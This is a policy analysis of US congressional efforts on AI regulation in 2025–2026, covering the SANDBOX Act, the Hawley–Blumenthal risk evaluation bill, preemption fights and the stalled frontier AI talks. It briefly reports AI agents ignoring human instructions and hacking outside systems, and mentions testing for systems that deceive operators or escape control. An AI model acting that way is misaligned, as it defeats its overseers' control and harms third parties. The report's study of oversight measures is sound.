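A waiver would last two years. The company could renew it four times, for ten years in all, and the director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement and failed to correct the problem. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue. The company would have to warn them that it was taking part in the scheme, and report within 72 hours any incident that harmed them. If the company broke the agreement, it would have 30 days to correct the problem before the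 director could revoke the waiver.

Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules that seemed unnecessary in light of the program. Congress could repeal or amend those rules through a joint resolution, but it would not vote on individual waivers. The bill would limit House debate on the resolution to two hours and stop senators from blocking the motion to take it up, though they could apparently still filibuster the resolution itself.

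Cruz argued that the sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete" within safety limits, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, his office cited Utah, which set up a sandbox for all industries in 2021, and the more than fifty countries that use sandboxes for financial services. The chip designer Arm welcomed the bill as a source of predictability, according to the committee's *WTAS*.

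At a hearing on the day he introduced the SANDBOX Act, Cruz said that a sandbox was "not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. That is true of statutes and consumers' lawsuits but not of the waived rules, since the bill's purpose is to excuse a company from rules that its competitors must obey.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to the director's power to overrule agency heads, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). This power seems the more serious problem. An agency that regulates medical devices, for example, knows far more about their dangers than the White House science office, and a company with political connections might expect more favorable treatment from the White House. Courts could review the decisions, but only after someone sued.

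### Hawley and Blumenthal turn to testing

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September. It would have created a new obligation for developers of the largest models, whereas Cruz's bill would have allowed companies exemptions from existing rules.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Department would have to set up a programme to test these systems, partly in secret, using experts who try to break their safeguards as a skilled attacker would. The testers would look for dangers including the use of AI as a weapon by terrorists or hostile states, threats to infrastructure, and systems that deceive their operators or escape their control.

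Developers would have to take part, and the department could demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not release the model, even as a free download, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Unlike the fines in Thune's bill, this one would keep growing until the developer complied.

The bill is narrower than the senators' 2023 licensing framework. It assigns the testing to an existing department for seven years instead of creating a new oversight body. It requires no licence and creates no right to sue. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The bill also calls for options to deal with AI far more capable than people, "including potential nationalization".

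The 2025 bill sets the threshold that the 2023 outline lacked, basing it on computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but the threshold would miss a small, specialised model like the virus-designing one that Brad Smith had imagined. It could also become outdated as developers learned to do more with less computing. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

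The bill requires a developer to take part in the programme and hand over what the department asks for, but it doesn't require the department to finish testing before a model's release or set a standard that the model must pass. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a stricter rule, reporting that developers would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market.

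The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, so two of the Republicans who had fought the moratorium now backed federal testing.

### A dangerous model under each bill

The SANDBOX Act would not delay the release of a new frontier model, even if its developer's tests suggested that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In September 2025 no federal rule required developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the developer would have no such rule to ask the government to waive.

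The SANDBOX Act would matter if an agency later wrote such a rule. If Thune's S. 3312 had become law, for instance, the Commerce Department's certification standards would have been agency rules, and a company could have applied for an exemption from them. The company would have had to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks, but the SANDBOX Act defines a health and safety risk as one "likely to cause" injury, death or serious illness, so a small chance of a catastrophic attack might not qualify. Thune's 2023 definition of significant risk had the same problem. Even if Commerce had refused the exemption, the OSTP director could have granted it.

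The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government a much better chance of finding out about the danger. If the model exceeded the computing threshold, the Energy Department could demand its weights and test it for this kind of misuse. The department could probably also demand the company's own test results, although the company would not have to volunteer them. The company could not use Cruz's sandbox to avoid the programme, because the statute itself would require it to take part.

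The department would then send the company a report and recommend ways to contain the risk. It could not order the company to follow the recommendations, so a company that had cooperated fully could still release the model despite the government's warning.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Efforts to preempt state AI laws resumed in November 2025. Trump urged Congress to add a federal AI standard to the defence bill or pass one separately, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, led a late push to include it in the defence bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it an attractive place for measures that might fail alone. But the bill is subject to the Senate's 60-vote rule, so this time Republicans could not have acted without Democrats.

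House Republican leaders supported the plan. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and other House members wrote to Thune and the other leaders that the 99–1 vote had already settled the matter. That overstates what the vote decided, because senators had rejected a ban without a federal standard, and Trump was now asking for a standard.

Thune was more cautious than he had been in June. "That's controversial, as you know," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*, adding that both sides were "kind of dug in". He thought the White House was looking for something "that works but preserves states' rights". He neither rejected preemption nor promised to find the votes for it. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech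 Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so besides the lawsuits, this one threatened to withhold funds from states with laws identified as burdensome. They could lose the BEAD money left over after they had paid for broadband construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*, which described the same threat in an earlier draft of the order, put the leftover money at $21 billion, or 42 times the sum the parliamentarian had let Cruz use.

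States could argue that the president had no right to impose a condition that the Senate had voted to remove. The administration could reply that the Senate had only declined to write the condition into law, and that the Commerce Department already had some discretion over the money. Trump seems to have recognised that this was not enough, because the order also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

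## 2026: Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiate a frontier AI bill

In September 2026, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which Thune's S. 3312 largely did not address. The talks stalled within the month, and Republicans lost control of Congress in November.

Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the Senate turned to frontier AI after AI agents ignored human instructions and hacked outside systems, and after researchers who had left leading AI companies publicly warned of the technology's dangers. Until then, much of Washington's debate about AI had concerned data centres and their electricity use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic phoned Thune before issuing a new public warning, and they discussed Thune's bill, according to Kight. More lawmakers were now willing to regulate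 AI, but McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might take some time.

### The draft as negotiators described it

The senators had not released the bill's text, so the terms come from aides, lobbyists and the senators themselves. Two Senate aides told Rozen on 11 September that the bill would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

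An aide and another person familiar with the talks told Rozen that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models it considered unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The extent of the power was "still being discussed".

Thune gave the other account on 23 September, when he told Kight that companies could opt into pre-deployment testing under the bill's language. Kight also wrote that the bill would require companies to report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to address them, but did not mention a power to block a release.

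Both accounts could be accurate, since the government could block a model based on the company's own report without testing the model itself. Negotiators could also have weakened or dropped the blocking power in the 12 days between the two accounts.

The aides also told Rozen that the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One gave the example of someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. This limit on state laws would be much narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, and it would cover the kind of danger where the case for a single national rule is strongest.

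Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on S. 3312 but had a very different scope (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). It would cover models based on their capabilities, as Hawley and Blumenthal's proposals did, rather than on how people used them.

Cruz had also changed his position, from accusing S. 3312 in 2024 of copying Europe's heavy-handed regulation to helping write its successor. According to Rozen, he described the new bill's subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill limited to such threats would not affect most AI products, and this one would also override some state laws, as Cruz had wanted since 2025.

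### Thune between Trump and Hawley

"Congress has a job to do," Thune told reporters on 14 September, his first day back after a five-week break. Asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he said it carried "some potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, Kight and colleagues reported. He also mentioned the race with China and complained that some people always described the worst case. In his interview with Kight nine days later, he said more bluntly that he thought the threats were real and that some people were doing "a lot of fear mongering".

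President Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and insisted that he alone should have authority to regulate it.

Thune told Kight that Trump was nevertheless "not really dug in". Thune had spoken privately with Trump a few weeks earlier and believed he was objecting partly to the "paranoia and noise" around AI. He thought Trump wanted companies, rather than Congress or the administration, to work out how to secure their systems. Thune's account is second-hand, he needed Trump's signature, and Trump's public statements suggest otherwise. But it may explain why Thune kept to a bill that left most of the work to companies.

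Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was cautious and not entirely consistent. On 14 September he said "we may need to do something", while pointing to existing guardrails and corporate responsibility. The next day he told reporters that companies "can self-police" and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He also ruled out a moratorium on developing AI, because the United States would lose its edge over China. (A halt to development was a different idea from Cruz's moratorium on state laws, and Thune's bill contained neither.)

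Other Republican senators were hard to place on a scale from strict to lenient. Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the state-law moratorium, rejected Trump's word "hoax". He wanted the industry to write its own rules first, and then Congress could put some of them into law. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, told Roll Call he saw no solution ready for a vote.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to bring up their existing evaluation bill for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley presented it as a modest step, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it". That description understates the bill's force, since it included heavy daily fines for companies that refused to take part, but it suggests that he was trying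 to win over Republicans who trusted the administration to handle the matter.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill that would require a "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems and leave companies in control of it. He planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Under that procedure, the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Kennedy considered a broader AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably also during the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

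A shutdown switch controlled by the company would help if a model began acting against its developer's wishes. It would help much less if a customer used the model to build a weapon, because the company might not find out until too late and could not switch off copies that people had already downloaded. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

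### Testing and rulemaking

According to Thune, Democrats had two main objections to the draft. They wanted pre-deployment testing to be mandatory, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to write AI rules.

Cantwell was not formally part of the negotiations in mid-September, but she had given feedback. In a post quoted by Rozen, she wrote that she wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to support cyberattacks or help develop biological and nuclear weapons. In the Senate, she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. She also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call.

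Klobuchar's position was closer to Cantwell's than her partnership with Thune might suggest. She told Rozen that the legislation she was working towards "includes requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". Thune told Kight that Klobuchar was trying to recruit more Democratic cosponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware, before reintroducing the bill.

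Optional testing is easier to defend when combined with a duty of care. Many companies would probably accept government testing, because refusing it might make it hard to prove later that they had taken reasonable precautions. Thune could also argue that mandatory testing would create the kind of bottleneck he had objected to in licensing if the laboratories had too few experts to keep up with new models.

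However, the companies most likely to decline would be those in the greatest hurry or with the most to hide. A duty of care could even discourage testing if it covered only known risks, since a company might then prefer not to look for others. Mandatory testing would remove that temptation, and the Democrats seem to have had the better case, at least for the few companies that build frontier models.

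The dispute over rulemaking is more evenly balanced. Thune worried that rulemaking power could give the executive branch too much control. His argument is a little surprising because his own 2023 bill, S. 3312, would have let Commerce issue binding standards. R Street had made a similar complaint about that bill.

The executive would still have discretion if Congress refused it the power, because someone would have to decide what counted as a reasonable precaution or an unsafe model. Without published rules, officials would decide case by case and judges would review some of their decisions, which companies might find harder to plan for. Congress could instead write detailed standards into the law, but it would then have to amend them whenever the technology changed.

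### The biological weapon case under the draft

The reported draft, unlike S. 3312, would clearly impose duties on a company whose own tests suggested that its new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The bill would cover the most advanced models, and the negotiators named biological weapons as one of the risks.

The company would have to take reasonable steps against the danger, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who could use it. According to Kight, it would also have to report the risk and produce a plan for dealing with it. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that the precautions were adequate.

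The terms are unsettled, but if the final bill contained the power that Rozen's sources described, the government could block the release and the company could go to court. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill, the Energy Department could only recommend precautions to a company that had cooperated. Congress would also have to decide whether the block stayed in force while the judge considered the case. If it didn't, the company could publish the model for anyone to download, and the ruling would come too late to prevent the release.

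If the final bill made testing optional and gave the government no power to block a release, as Thune described it, the company could decline a government test. The government would still learn of the danger from the company's report if the report was due before release. Optional testing would matter more if the company had never tested for biological misuse, because it would have nothing to report.

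A state probably could not enforce its own law against such a release. Preemption would therefore protect the public better only if the federal duty were at least as strict as the state's.

### The talks stall

The senators seemed close to an agreement on 10 September, when Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described Cantwell's public concerns and a "rocky road ahead", though the bill remained the most likely vehicle for action that year. Thune said on 14 September that he hoped to reintroduce it soon, but the next day he wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction".

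The House planned to sit for only one more week before the election and the Senate for about three. By late September, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of a bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. As chair, he could have tried to push a bill through committee on Republican votes, but it would still have needed Democratic support to reach 60 votes on the floor.

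Cruz also blocked a Democratic bill on access to AI models before their release. Its sponsor, Mark Warner of Virginia, vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 1 October 2026). Cruz's objection prevented the bill from passing by unanimous consent. It could still pass by a vote, but Warner needed floor time, which Thune controlled.

Trump, meanwhile, signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Johnson had said in mid-September that he and the president were "summoning" the industry's leaders to the White House. Thune had said that Trump preferred to let companies find their own ways to secure their systems, and a voluntary accord fits that preference. But a company under commercial pressure can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty.

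### The election and the plans for 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Thune kept his post as Republican leader but will lose control of the floor schedule in January. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, backed by progressive groups, challenged Schumer for the Democratic leadership, arguing that the party needed a new face after Schumer's decade as leader, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, according to two people familiar with the result cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

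The contest was mainly about leadership and the party's direction, and the two men agreed on most issues. But on 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the candidates, asking them to put AI safety on their agenda from the first day. Schumer had named a different priority after the election, protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

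Other Democrats had more ambitious plans for AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts planned to pursue bills that would require independent experts to evaluate leading models and clarify that companies could be liable for harm their systems caused. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies, similar to the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. Control of the committees would also let Democrats compel executives to testify. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party saw AI's rapid growth as a reason to act.

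Trahan already had a Republican partner in Jay Obernolte of California. Their FRONTIER Act originally would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the bill would no longer advance. A revised outline would require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue and let a new Commerce Department office order them to correct serious risks. That is close to what Cantwell wanted from the Senate bill.

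Congress still had no consensus bill on 27 November, during the lame-duck session, according to Faisal, who drew partly on reporting by the *New York Times*. He blamed rivalry between committees more than disagreement over policy. Rivalry may well have slowed the House and Senate, but it doesn't explain why Thune's talks with Cruz and Klobuchar stalled. The three were already working together, and Thune named testing and rulemaking as the obstacles.

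Even with their new majority, Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. According to the Reuters report that Claims Journal republished, Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, suggested that Democrats could try to attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. He thought a crisis could also build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and rated the chances of legislation "much higher than people anticipate".
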